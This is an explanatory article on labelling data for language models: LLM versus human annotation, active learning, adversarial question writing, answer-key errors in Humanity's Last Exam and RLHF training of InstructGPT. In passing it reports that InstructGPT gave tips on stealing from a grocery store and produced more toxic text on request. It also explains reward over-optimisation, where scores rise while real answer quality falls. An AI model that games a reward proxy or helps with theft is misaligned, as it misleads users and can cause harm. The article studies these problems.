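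german-bert still scored 2.2 points higher with human labels than with GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool, but a single failed training run might explain the gap. Across all 40 runs with those GPT-5.2 labels, the standard deviation was 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 for Qwen3.5. A classifier that answers "no" to every comment would score about 44. If one of german-bert's ten runs had produced such a classifier, the other nine would average about 75, slightly above the score with human labels. The published averages fit this explanation well but do not prove it.

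With equal numbers of labels, the wording of the task determined whether human or GPT-5.2 labels produced better classifiers. When asked one question, GPT-5.2 marked 40.0% of the 5,000 shared comments as anti-immigrant, compared with 28.1% when asked two questions. Human annotators marked 22.8%. Classifiers trained on 3,800 of the one-question labels scored two to five points lower than those trained on the two-question labels. They also scored lower than those trained on human labels on every encoder.

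Hakimi and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-question version makes large-scale LLM labelling worthwhile. With the whole pool labelled, the one-question labels also beat the human ones on three encoders, by 1.4 to 2.5 points, and practically tied on the fourth. The two prompts also differed in more than the number of questions. The one-question prompt told GPT-5.2 to count opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, although the researchers had wanted to keep the two separate. The two-question prompt used the annotators' German guidelines and asked for a short reason with each answer.

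The paper finds that none of its four active learning methods reliably beat random selection. Averaged over the ten rounds, entropy did better than random in eight of twelve comparisons (four encoders, each with human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels), tied in two and did worse in two. Core-Set, which ignores uncertainty and picks comments unlike those already labelled, did worse in all twelve. A developer who has to choose a method in advance could therefore easily do worse than random selection. Still, entropy with human labels finished ahead of random selection on all four encoders, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, so the paper's conclusion may be slightly too negative about that method. Even so, 530 well-chosen human labels cost more than GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool and produced weaker classifiers on every encoder.

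### What the design favoured

Each of the 3,800 human training labels was one person's opinion, and the six annotators differed in strictness. In the main round, one of them marked 37% of comments as anti-immigrant, while three others marked 16% or 17%. The classifiers had to learn from all these standards, whereas GPT-5.2 applied a single one. Majority votes or expert labels might have trained better classifiers, although with three votes per comment the same budget would have covered only about 1,270 comments. The study tested neither option and did not combine human and LLM labels.

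The gold labels, by contrast, favour classifiers trained on human labels, because the same six people labelled both the gold set and the human training set. The tweet study had the same bias. GPT-5.2's results are more impressive for having overcome this disadvantage. An outside expert relabelled 120 gold comments and agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% where the annotators had been unanimous and 71.8% where they had split.

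Human gold labels also revealed errors that barely affect the overall scores. Annotators classified 33% of 51 comments about border control as anti-immigrant, while GPT-5.2 classified 82% that way and Qwen3.5 88%. Many of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged in the one-question test attacked politicians, rather than immigrants, over the opening of the border in 2015. The test set contained only about 11 border comments, so leaving them out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.4 points. But a platform using such a classifier would probably remove legitimate political speech on this subject.

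Classifiers trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They were more than 90% confident in 11% to 39% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviewed only uncertain predictions would miss more of these errors.

Filtering the corpus with Llama made random selection look better than it would in many projects. GPT-5.2 labeled 5,651 comments in the filtered pool as anti-immigrant, which is about 22% of the pool but only 2% of the original corpus. A random sample of 500 comments would include more than a hundred anti-immigrant ones if drawn from the pool, but only about ten if drawn from the corpus. Active learning might have been far more useful on the unfiltered corpus, where these comments were rare.

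The filter may also have dropped hostile comments. To check this, Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read 500 of the rejected comments, and it found no references to immigration. That result is still compatible with up to 0.6% of the rejected comments referring to immigration, or about 1,500 missed comments. Neither the check nor the test set would reveal coded language that both models failed to recognise.

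Finally, the study only simulated active learning. The labels already existed, and the researchers revealed each one when the classifier selected its comment. They also began with 15 hostile and 15 harmless comments, a balance they could arrange only because they knew the labels. In a real project, people would have to label about 70 random comments to find 15 hostile ones.

### Why choosing can fail

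Hakimi and colleagues used each encoder to select its own training data. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* also tested training a model on data that a different model had selected. It used three types of text classifier on four datasets and selected 20% of the pool by entropy. The selected data beat random data in 10 of 12 cases when the same type of model had selected it, but in only 10 of 24 when another type had.

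On film reviews, for instance, a neural network called an LSTM scored 67.2% with random data, 67.0% with data it had chosen itself and 65.1% with data chosen by a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. In the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text, however, chosen data beat random data in all eight combinations, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, whichever model had chosen it.

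Choosing which items to label can also fail because the pool contains many items that the model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random selection, and some did worse.

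To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct answer to each question as training went on. In VQA-2, a large dataset, and others like it, that probability started and stayed low for 25% to 30% of the questions. Some of these questions in VQA-2 required reading text in a picture, such as the first word on a black car, and others required outside knowledge. In GQA, another of the four datasets, some, such as "what is on the shelf?", had several correct answers. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers. The selection methods kept picking them because the model remained uncertain about them, and so used much of the early budget on questions from which the model learned almost nothing.

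When the researchers removed the half of the pool that the model found hardest to learn, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, but removing outliers this way isn't a remedy because it requires labels for the whole pool. Which items are outliers also depends on the model. For example, a question about text in a picture can help only a model that is able to read.

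Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, argue that simulations may underestimate how well active learning works. Researchers usually run them on published datasets, whose creators have often removed unclear items and items that annotators disagreed on. The remaining data may be so uniform that any sample is about as good as any other. If a dataset contains junk, the simulated learner may keep selecting it, whereas people in a real project could notice and discard it.

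They also give reasons why simulations may overestimate active learning, such as starting sets balanced using known labels and test data from the same period as the training data. They think underestimation is more likely, but this is a hypothesis they did not test. Simulations also treat every label as taking the same amount of time. Items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so a project could reduce the number of labels by more than it reduces working time.

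### Active learning in real projects

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Thirty-three described a project since 2020 in which people had labelled data with active learning. They considered 91% of these projects successful and active learning effective in 67%, and 28 of the 33 would use it again. Common complaints were unsuitable tools and the effort of setting it up. These results are respondents' impressions, and the researchers had personally invited 601 people who had published papers on active learning and may like the method more than most.

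Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* reports the largest saving, for a system that detects unsafe or misleading advertisements. An LLM first labels a large collection of ads, for example as clickbait or not. The system then finds similar ads with opposite labels, experts label those ads, and the developers retrain the model and repeat the process. In Google's experiments, this cut the training data from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500, while the model's agreement with experts rose by up to 65%. The improvement came from the larger of two models. According to the technology site Kocpc, the smaller one roughly matched its earlier performance.

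However, Google changed both how it selected the ads and who labelled them. Crowd workers had labelled the 100,000 ads, while experts labelled the few hundred. Better labels could account for much of the gain, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with 500 randomly chosen ads labelled by experts. Selection probably helped, since about 95% of the ads were harmless and a random 500 would have contained only about 25 bad ones.

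*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter now running in Google's search advertising that also relies on targeted human labels. The filter is meant to catch ads that become offensive next to a particular search, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a child's graduation dress. The researchers looked for borderline cases among ads that resembled known offensive ones, and people labelled several thousand of these cases. A large model trained on these labels then labelled billions more examples, which were used to train a small, fast model. The small model cut the number of offensive ads shown by more than 80% compared with the previous filter. However, its design was also new, and the researchers did not compare their selection with a random one, so the result does not show how much the choice of ads to label contributed.

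These reports show that developers use targeted labelling and are often pleased with it, but they do not measure how many labels the targeting saved. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* points out that measuring the saving requires a second, randomly chosen set of labels, and that paying for this set defeats the purpose of active learning.

### When disagreement is information

A majority vote treats the minority's answers as mistakes, and sometimes they are. Hakimi and colleagues dismissed one annotator who failed the attention checks, which told people exactly which answers to select. They dismissed another who passed the checks but whose judgements of whether comments were negative barely matched anyone else's (an average kappa of 0.13). That person may have misunderstood the guidelines, or may have understood them but had a different idea of hostility. In the second case,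 the dismissal removed a real point of view from both the training labels and the gold labels.

Patterns in the disagreement can help distinguish the two. The strictest of the remaining annotators flagged 65% of the comments about welfare and economic competition, compared with 18% to 33% for the other five. On comments cheering for the AfD, the same person flagged 6%, in line with everyone else. Carelessness would probably have affected both subjects. Across all the annotators, pairs agreed on 95% of the gold comments that cheered for the AfD but on only 56% of those about violent crime. Disagreement that clusters like this suggests that people interpret a subject differently or that the instructions don't settle it. (In the latter case, rewriting the question may be better than collecting more votes.)

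A majority label loses useful information whenever the size of the minority matters. Suppose that 40% of people would find a comment hostile. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it hostile about 35% of the time, so the label depends partly on who was asked. If a platform wanted to review every comment that at least a quarter of its users would find hostile, a classifier trained on majority labels could not identify them, because a comment that 40% of people find hostile and one that nobody does can both be labelled "not hostile".

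Developers can keep this information by using the share of votes as the label. Hakimi and colleagues did so in one check, scoring a comment with k hostile votes out of N as (k + 1) / (N + 2) so that a handful of votes would not imply certainty. The comment about criminal Ukrainians, with four votes out of six, scores 62.5%, and a unanimous six scores 87.5%. GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool still gave better results than the human labels on the same three encoders, although the lead on one shrank to 0.3 points. Gold labels estimated with the Dawid-Skene method gave the same ranking of human and GPT-5.2 labels.

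Most of the gold comments had only three votes, which is too few to estimate a share well. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, which found that a reliable test needed at least ten people per item rather than the usual three to five. With a fixed budget, the best balance between the number of items and the votes per item depended on the purpose. A test based on majority answers benefits from many items with fewer votes each, while measuring the range of opinion takes more votes per item.

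More votes help only if they come from the people whose opinions matter for the decision. All six TikTok annotators lived in Germany. Five were white and one was Asian, and the researchers did not ask about their politics. Even a hundred votes from a similar group would measure that group's opinion more precisely, but could not show how the immigrants described in the comments would judge them.

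## Writing questions that a model gets wrong

In adversarial data collection, people try to write new items that a given model gets wrong, instead of labeling existing items as they do in active learning.

The worker reads a short passage, types a question about it, highlights the correct answer in the passage and then sees the model's answer. If the model is wrong, the worker usually earns a bonus, and other people check that the question makes sense and that the highlighted answer is right.

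In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions themselves to fool a model. One question asked what Eric Fellner, a film producer, was working on. The right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The software counted this as correct because it only compared words and accepted any answer with an F1 score above 0.4. All four of the model's words appear in the right answer, so precision is 1. Four of the right answer's seven words appear in the model's, so recall is 4/7 and the F1 score is about 0.73. In total, the software counted wrong answers as correct for ten of the 100 questions.

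The hope is that a model's failures will direct people to what it has not yet learned. People who write examples without seeing a model tend to repeat the same few patterns, and a model can learn those patterns in place of the task. (Trainers who correct a robot in the situations its own mistakes lead to have a similar hope.)

The risk is that workers find one weakness and exploit it. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that their model tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean" and left out the mysterious island. They fooled the model 45 times, but thought that many of the successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in practice. The work was also slow. A person working alone needed almost 26 minutes per successful question, even though all three researchers had postgraduate degrees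 in linguistics or language technology.

### One round of trying to fool a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether questions written to fool a model make better training data. They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model of the time, and another tried to fool ELECTRA, a slightly better one, while the third wrote ordinary questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage, and the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay.

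Kaushik and colleagues then built three equal-sized training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those two into the first set. They put two randomly chosen questions from the same five into the second set and two ordinary questions about the same passage into the third. They repeated the procedure for ELECTRA and trained BERT, ELECTRA and a related model, RoBERTa, on each set.

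RoBERTa did better on adversarial questions from an earlier project after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. It gave exactly the right answer to 21.9%, 30.2% and 46.3% of the questions in three test sets, compared with 12.8%, 20.0% and 40.0%. BERT gained at most two points on two of these sets and lost five points on the third.

The researchers also ran out-of-domain tests on 12 other datasets, with questions about biomedicine, news stories, school textbooks and trivia, among other subjects. There, ordinary questions usually made better training data. Averaging the published results over the 12 datasets gives these percentages of exactly right answers:

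| Model trained | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions written to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

BERT did worse on all 12 datasets when trained on the questions written to fool a model than when trained on ordinary ones. RoBERTa and ELECTRA did worse on all except DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model. Adding 23,100 existing questions to each training set narrowed the average gap for BERT from about ten points to six.

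On the out-of-domain datasets, most of the drop in performance seems to come from keeping only the questions that fooled the model, although Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool a model explains their results better than succeeding does. Models trained on randomly chosen questions from workers trying to fool BERT scored within one to three points of models trained on ordinary questions. Keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered scores by another five to seven points.

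One reason may be that the questions that fooled BERT covered a narrower range. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so questions about them rarely earned a bonus. People outside the experiment still ask such questions, but a model trained on the ones that fooled BERT had fewer examples of them to learn from. A few workers also ignored the instructions and wrote puzzles about the passage itself, such as one about the largest number in it.

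### Twenty rounds with a model that keeps learning

In the BERT and ELECTRA experiment, the models stayed the same while people wrote questions. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a model learns from each round of questions and people then have to find new weaknesses.

Their workers read a passage and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not. One statement about the scientist Michael Faraday was that he had at least nine uncles or aunts. It followed from the passage, but the model got it wrong. To make 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as sound and yellow fever. They compared three methods, with different workers for each:

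- Workers wrote statements without a model.
- Workers tried to fool a model that never changed.
- Workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far.

Each method produced 550 statements per round. At least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a statement if the first three agreed. If they disagreed, two more workers labelled it, and the researchers kept it if four of the five agreed. After 20 rounds, each method had yielded about 7,000 usable statements.

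Experts wrote the statements in the main test without a model. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 of them, and five other researchers wrote 320. The authors then removed 21 statements that crowd workers could not label reliably. Individual workers labeled 93.2% of the rest correctly.

The model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but its accuracy soon levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on statements written against a changing model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on statements written against the fixed model had an accuracy between the two.

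Data selected for one model in active learning can be less useful to another, but statements written to fool the changing model also helped ALBERT, which nobody had tried to fool. ALBERT reached 85.8% when trained on these statements and 83.1% when trained on ordinary ones.

Labels were easier to guess from the ordinary statements alone. A model that saw the statements without the passages guessed 75.4% of the labels correctly for the ordinary set and 69.7% for the set written against the changing model. Workers facing the changing model also wrote longer and more varied sentences, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds.

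Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still considered adversarial statements better value, since adding more ordinary ones no longer helped much. Judging by their results, ordinary collection is better for a project that can run only a few rounds.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The experts in the second one wrote new statements, but about the same ten passages that the crowd workers had used. When Wallace and colleagues used two existing tests based on other material, all three methods gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the starting model. So Wallace and colleagues found a gain on familiar passages, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found losses on unfamiliar ones. This doesn't explain why adversarial data did harm on unfamiliar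 material in one experiment and made no difference in the other.

The number of rounds is one possible reason. Another is that Wallace and colleagues trained on every statement that passed the checks, including those that did not fool the model, so their data is more like the middle column of the table above. They also had every label checked, while Kaushik and colleagues had only about a fifth of their questions checked.

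A third experiment makes the number of rounds look less important. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) also randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages with or without a model to fool. They used a single fixed model and had three people check every question. They then trained ELECTRA on 2,000 questions of each kind. On out-of-domain tests from the same collection that Kaushik and colleagues had used, ELECTRA averaged an F1 of 58.8 when trained on the adversarial questions and 52.0 when trained on the others. On SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary questions, it scored slightly lower with adversarial training, at 85.0 against 85.7.

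Only 1.9% of the workers' questions were valid ones that this model got wrong, compared with 0.6% of the ordinary questions. The benefit must therefore have come mainly from how people wrote when they were trying to fool a model, and very little from the questions that succeeded. This fits the suggestion by Kaushik and colleagues that the attempt matters more than the outcome, though here the attempt helped.

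Bartolo and colleagues note that their datasets were small and that adversarial data may help more when data is scarce. But Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary data gave better results after their first four rounds, which produced 2,200 statements before checking, about as many examples as Bartolo and colleagues used. The tasks, the passages and the models that people tried to fool also differed. None of the three experiments varied the checking, the number of rounds and the strength of the model separately, so it is unclear which matters most. This work also did not test whether 20 rounds on thousands of passages would help with unfamiliar passages.

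The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier and are now obsolete for answering questions. Workers in the first experiment wrote five questions in two to three minutes, and a current LLM would answer most questions written that quickly correctly. Training on the few it got wrong might have a different effect, so the gains and losses above are a poor guide to what adversarial data would do for a current model. Keeping only the questions that a model fails can also fill a dataset with wrong answers, and this risk grows as models improve.

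### How selection collects wrong answer keys

A model's answer can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the questions people write have a wrong key, and that the model misses 10% of the correctly keyed questions and 95% of the wrongly keyed ones, since it rarely makes the same mistake as the writer. Of 10,000 questions, the model misses 950 of the 9,500 with a correct key and 475 of the 500 with a wrong key. Someone who keeps only the missed questions ends up with 1,425, a third of which have a wrong key.

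In general, if e is the share of wrong keys, and the model misses a share w of the wrongly keyed questions and c of the correctly keyed ones, the share of wrong keys among the retained questions is

ew / (ew + (1 − e)c).

A better model misses fewer correctly keyed questions, so c falls while w stays high. If the model in the example missed 2% of the correctly keyed questions, wrong keys would make up 71% of the questions retained, even though the writers were no more careless than before. The same applies to ambiguous questions, because a model may choose a defensible answer that differs from the writer's.

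Wrong answer keys may have affected the questions that fooled BERT. About 13,600 of the 50,000 questions written against BERT (27%) fooled it. If 5% of all the keys were wrong and BERT missed 95% of those questions, about 17% of the fooling questions would have had a wrong key. Kaushik and colleagues discarded a worker's questions only if at least 20% of the ones they checked were faulty, so a worker with a 15% error rate could have stayed in. They did not report how many of the fooling questions had wrong keys, so this is only a possible explanation for why those questions worked poorly as training data.

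Checking every question after the selection helps, but the reviewers have to be very good. In the example with 1,425 questions, reviewers who found four out of five wrong answer keys would still leave 95 among the remaining 1,045 questions, or 9%. Wallace and colleagues used a stricter check, which removed 37% of the statements written against the changing model and 30% of the ordinary ones. The difference is consistent with the idea that trying to fool a model produces more mistaken or ambiguous statements.

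### Humanity's Last Exam

The most prominent test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. Models were by then scoring above 90% on popular tests of academic knowledge, and the makers wanted harder questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

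Contributors earned $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors submitted an answer and a detailed explanation with each question, and several leading models then tried to answer it. The question went forward only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

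That filter could have greatly increased the share of wrong keys. If models missed 95% of the wrongly keyed questions, and 3.5% of the attempts had a wrong key, then about 18% of the questions that passed would have had one. (The real figure for the attempts is unknown, and some were probably revised versions of the same question.)

Next, reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection, which included 2,500 public questions and a separate private set. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Humanity’s Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Many questions at this level take longer to check, so a wrong answer with a plausible explanation could get through.

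The makers therefore invited the public to report errors after the release. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, this programme ran until 21 March 2025, and the makers replaced flagged questions before finalising the set of 2,500 on 3 April.

Later that year, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It combined AI analysis with human review and estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 percentage points. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to the brief reviews.

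An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be mistaken or out of date. Contributors could also draw on their own unpublished research, which a literature search would not find. The 29% figure can't be applied to the whole exam, because chemistry, biology and medicine account for only about 450 of the 2,500 questions. Mathematics accounts for 41%, and a proof can often settle whether a mathematical answer is correct.

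Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, where they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set. For a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18% when several experts reviewed each question. It rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how the two sides counted objections.

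Even the makers' lower figure for these subjects is high for an answer key. Experts may disagree with an answer that is correct, but if 18% of the keyed answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82%. Flawed problems limit scores on SWE-bench Verified in a similar way.

The low scores that first made the exam famous also partly reflect this selection. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 8.0%, while GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%. The makers describe the low scores as "partially by design", since they had tried to remove the questions that existing models could answer, so the early scores do not estimate how often those models failed on expert questions in general. The makers also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, because a model that guesses will sometimes correctly answer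 a question it missed during the filtering.

The audit led FutureHouse to release HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks, and Phan and colleagues to announce HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating as people reported problems. FutureHouse's set should have fewer wrong answer keys, but it may also be easier, since its checks favour answers supported by published research, which a model could have learned from the same papers. A higher score on it could therefore reflect better keys, easier questions or both. To tell these apart, experts would have to correct the rejected questions as well and test the same model on them.

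## Ranking a model's answers to train InstructGPT

Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, unlike questions about a passage, which usually have one correct answer. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in internet text, where one writing assignment may well follow another. People can say which of two frog stories they prefer, even though nobody could write an answer key that covers every good one.

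In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such preference comparisons to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that score well under a reward learned from human judgements. Researchers had already used RLHF to control simulated robots, play Atari games and summarise text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, with making RLHF widely known.

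### From written answers to a trained model

The annotators began by writing demonstrations, the answers they wanted the model to give, for about 13,000 prompts. They had also written most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers.

They then collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from OpenAI's customers. An annotator ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons, so ranking is much faster than comparing one pair at a time.

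A reward model learned from these comparisons to give each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 imply a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 imply the same, because only the difference counts.

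Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

−log P(preferred answer beats the other),

averaged over all the pairs from a prompt and then over all prompts. If the model gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1 and the annotator prefers the first, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator prefers the second, it is 1.31, and the scores get a stronger push in the other direction.

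The last step needed no new human labels. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 other customer prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β was 0.02. If an answer has 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and training has made each of them twice as likely, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4, which would cancel out a lead of 2 to 1 in reward. The logarithm in this formula, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how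 much a model has changed.

### Who did the ranking

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI set rough cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6, so the screening partly selected people who shared the researchers' judgement.

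Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. Three quarters were under 35. The largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

The annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, similar to the agreement in the study of TikTok comments about immigration. A second group of annotators, who had not gone through the screening and produced no training data, agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons.

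To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there was no majority vote to cancel out individual mistakes. The reward model still learned preferences that the annotators shared. When the researchers trained it on four fifths of the annotators and tested it on the rest, it predicted 69.6% of the new annotators' choices, which is nearly as often as one annotator agreed with another. For the annotators it was trained on, it predicted 72.4%.

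Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of these contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. During training, the researchers told annotators to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. As a result, InstructGPT offered tips when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. For the final evaluation, the researchers told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

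### What demonstrations and rankings each added

Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not in the training set. The second group of annotators preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first.

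These comparisons combine the effects of demonstrations and rankings, because GPT-3 was trained on neither. Comparing InstructGPT with the model trained only on demonstrations is a fairer test of the rankings, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to that model 73.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 85% preference over GPT-3 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.7, and the 73.4% preference to a gap of about 1.0. By this rough estimate, the rankings contributed 1.0 of the total and the demonstrations 0.7.

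The rankings came on top of the demonstrations, however, and required a lot of extra work. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how well the model would have performed if the annotators had spent those hours writing more demonstrations instead. They also used the reward model's scores to choose the best version of the demonstration model, so this baseline benefited a little from the rankings.

The rankings seem to have mattered most for truthfulness. TruthfulQA's 817 questions test whether models repeat common myths. Depending on the wording of the prompt, GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 23–25% of them, the demonstration model to 21–27%, and InstructGPT to 32–69%.

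Reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on some standard tests. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions requiring calculation (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
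| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the final InstructGPT. To recover the lost abilities, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. This worked for most of the tests, though translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3's level. In an experiment with the smallest model, strengthening the drift penalty instead did not undo the losses, even at 100 times the usual size. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for offensive language.

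### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came from instructing annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty is often good, but a reward model may learn that more is always better.

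Reward over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score until the answers get worse by the standard the score was meant to capture. Random error in the scores cannot explain this decline by itself. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 3 points above average are then only 1.5 points better than average, because the other 1.5 points are error. A higher score still means a better answer on average.

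The larger danger is that training produces answers unlike any that people ranked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If annotators always ranked the longer answer higher, and never saw the kind of rambling ten-page answer they would have objected to, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

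Measuring this decline with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against the small ones and tracked both the small and gold models' scores. The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

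They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

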